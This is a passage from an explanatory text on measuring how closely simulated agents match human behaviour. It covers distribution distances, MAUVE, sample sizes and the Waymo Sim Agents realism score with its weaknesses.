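An agent's average surprisal can also match the clerk's even when its individual batches don't. Suppose an agent imitating the clerk checks every form in half of its batches and skips 20 forms in each of the others. The two kinds of batch have surprisals of 0.152 and 0.786 bits per form, which average 0.469, the same as the clerk's. Comparing the full distribution of surprisal would detect this agent, but not the one that only turns left.

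Other whole-run statistics fill some of the gap. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) counts how often strings of each length recur. For example, "banana" contains five two-letter strings, but only three different ones, so there are two repeats. In one novel, strings of up to nearly 60 characters recurred. Shuffling the letters kept each letter's frequency the same, but repeats then stopped at a much shorter length. Long texts by GPT models differed from novels of similar length, and the difference varied with model size. A builder could count repeated strings of actions in the same way.

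### Distances between distributions

When each run produces a single number, the Wasserstein distance introduced with the kitchen experiment is easy to compute. The builder sorts 100 human values and 100 agent values, pairs them in order and averages the gaps.

In the company where half the clerks check forms with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.81, an agent that checks with probability 0.9 matches the pooled frequency exactly, so the distance for single actions is zero. The distance for skipped forms per batch of 100 is about 6.6 forms, because the agent tends to skip around 10 forms per batch, while half the clerks skip around 1 and the other half around 19.

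The result of a test depends on what the builder measures. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, compared traffic simulators by the Wasserstein distance between simulated and recorded acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Two simulators had almost the same distance, 0.348 and 0.355, but collision rates of 23.9 and 36.9 per cent. Measuring road users one at a time also misses how they interact. When two simulated cars meet at a narrow bridge, each may go rather than wait half the time, as in real traffic, yet both may sometimes go at once. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) therefore recommends measures for whole scenes as well as for single vehicles.

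With many measurements per run, the distance also becomes noisy, and even two sets of human runs will be some distance apart. Pearce and colleagues supplemented it with density and coverage, two measures from work on image generators. Both use a ball around each human state, just large enough to reach a fixed number of its nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one agent state. Density is the average number of balls that an agent state falls in, divided by that fixed number of neighbours.

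Neither measure is very sensitive to how often each behaviour occurs. If 90 per cent of people take one route and 10 per cent another, an agent that splits evenly between them can score nearly as well as a perfect one, since it takes both routes and no others.

MAUVE, the score for collections of text, works similarly. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, a clustering method uses them to sort human and generated texts into groups, and the score measures how closely the two sets of group sizes agree. It can detect that a whole topic or style is missing, but not differences within a group or differences that the language model's numbers don't capture. In Meister and colleagues' story test, it did not distinguish plain sampling from nucleus sampling, although one produced text that was more surprising than human writing and the other produced text that was less surprising.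 MAUVE also needs large samples, and scores are comparable only if they use the same language model, text length and number of groups.

### How many runs and how many people

If a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at 299 runs. Measuring how often it occurs takes many more runs, because a single sighting is weak evidence of its frequency.

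| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| See a 1% behaviour at least once, with 95% probability | 299 |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 points | about 380 |
| Estimate a rate near 1% to within half a point | about 1,500 |
| Detect that people do something 1% of the time and the agent 2%, with 80% probability | about 2,300 from each |

(The middle rows use 95 per cent margins, and the last allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.)

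These figures assume independent runs, but runs by the same person are not independent. If half of all drivers are aggressive and a builder records ten drivers, the share of aggressive drivers in the sample has a standard error of 16 percentage points, whether each driver supplies three runs or 3,000.

Carlson allowed for this by resampling players instead of decisions. For players rated above 3000, the test data contained 36,650 decisions by only 105 people. Matilda reduced log loss for these players by 21.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 17.8 to 26.1.

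Testing many statistics creates false alarms. A perfectly representative agent that takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent error rate, fails at least one 64 per cent of the time. It is easier to make the opposite mistake of passing an unrepresentative agent, because almost any agent passes every test when there are few enough runs. Anyone reporting a pass should therefore state the smallest difference the test could have detected.

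### Realism scores in traffic simulation

Developers of self-driving cars need simulated road users that behave like real ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public contest for building them. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not running a formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes a benchmark in which a simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Each scene has only one recorded future, so the benchmark cannot compare the simulated and real distributions directly. Instead, it builds a histogram from the 32 versions for each of ten features, including speed, distance to other road users, collisions and red-light violations, and calculates how probable the recorded value is under each histogram. The realism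 score is a weighted average of these results.

The table combines results from Pourkeshavarz and colleagues with reference points from Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*.

| System | Realism score | Position error of the closest run |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.399 | 7.51 m |
| CNeVA, Lu and colleagues' simulator | 0.715 | 1.80 m |
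| LLM2AD | 0.7779 | 1.28 m |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 1.33 m |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 1.29 m |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 1.42 m |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 1.31 m |
| The recorded future itself | 0.833 | 0 m |

The top four are within 0.001 of each other. LLM2AD comes closest to the recorded paths but has a lower realism score, so the two columns measure different things. The last row is only a rough ceiling, because it comes from a 2024 paper and the scoring has changed since. No representative simulator should reach it, because that would require knowing which of several plausible futures happened.

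The score averages likelihoods over scenes instead of their logarithms, so it has the same weakness as the average probability in the first table. Suppose a driver runs a red light in 4 per cent of scenes, and nothing in the first second helps predict which ones. A simulator in which nobody ever runs a red light averages 0.96 on that feature, while one that reproduces the true rate averages 0.96² + 0.04², or about 0.92.

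In practice the effect may be small. In *Trajeglish* (2023), a temperature of 1.5 initially scored best. After Waymo corrected its collision checks in December 2023, the simulator was tuned again and scored best with a temperature of 1 and no truncation, which is plain sampling. A fault in a metric can therefore lead a builder to choose the wrong temperature.

With only 32 runs per scene, a behaviour with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each run will be missing from the histogram in nearly three quarters of scenes. AutoWorld pushes its samples apart, which raised its score on a validation set from 0.760 to 0.775. Part of that gain may come from how the benchmark estimates probabilities, because a few samples fill more of the histogram when they are spread out. Samples chosen this way are not independent draws, so their frequencies need a separate check.

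In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse ran the scoring code on altered recordings. Adding one collision to each of the 32 versions lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single version barely changed it, because the score records only whether each version contains a collision. The score also doesn't depend on when events happen.

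The recordings contain errors. In 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2 per cent of recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road, and attributes the collisions almost entirely to faulty labels. Copies of the recordings with all these events removed scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Real simulators probably do better because some of the labels are predictable, for example when the map places a parked car off the road from the start. A representative simulator should reproduce drivers' real mistakes and leave out the labelling errors, but both affect the score in the same way.

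Developers have also begun to train on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward for reinforcement learning, so the score is no longer an independent test of that simulator. Lu and colleagues reached 0.715 partly by selecting among 128 candidate runs. Their figure therefore describes the simulator with that selection step, not its ordinary samples.

Other measures can detect problems that the score misses. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for all moving road users, because the benchmark evaluates only a selected subset. These extra measures also need checking. *TrafficSim* (2021) warns that a simulator can score well on a diversity measure by producing varied but unrealistic traffic. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem when they steered an early version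 of CNeVA towards lower speeds. Its response was six times as strong as the final version's, but 76 per cent of the steered road users had stopped moving.
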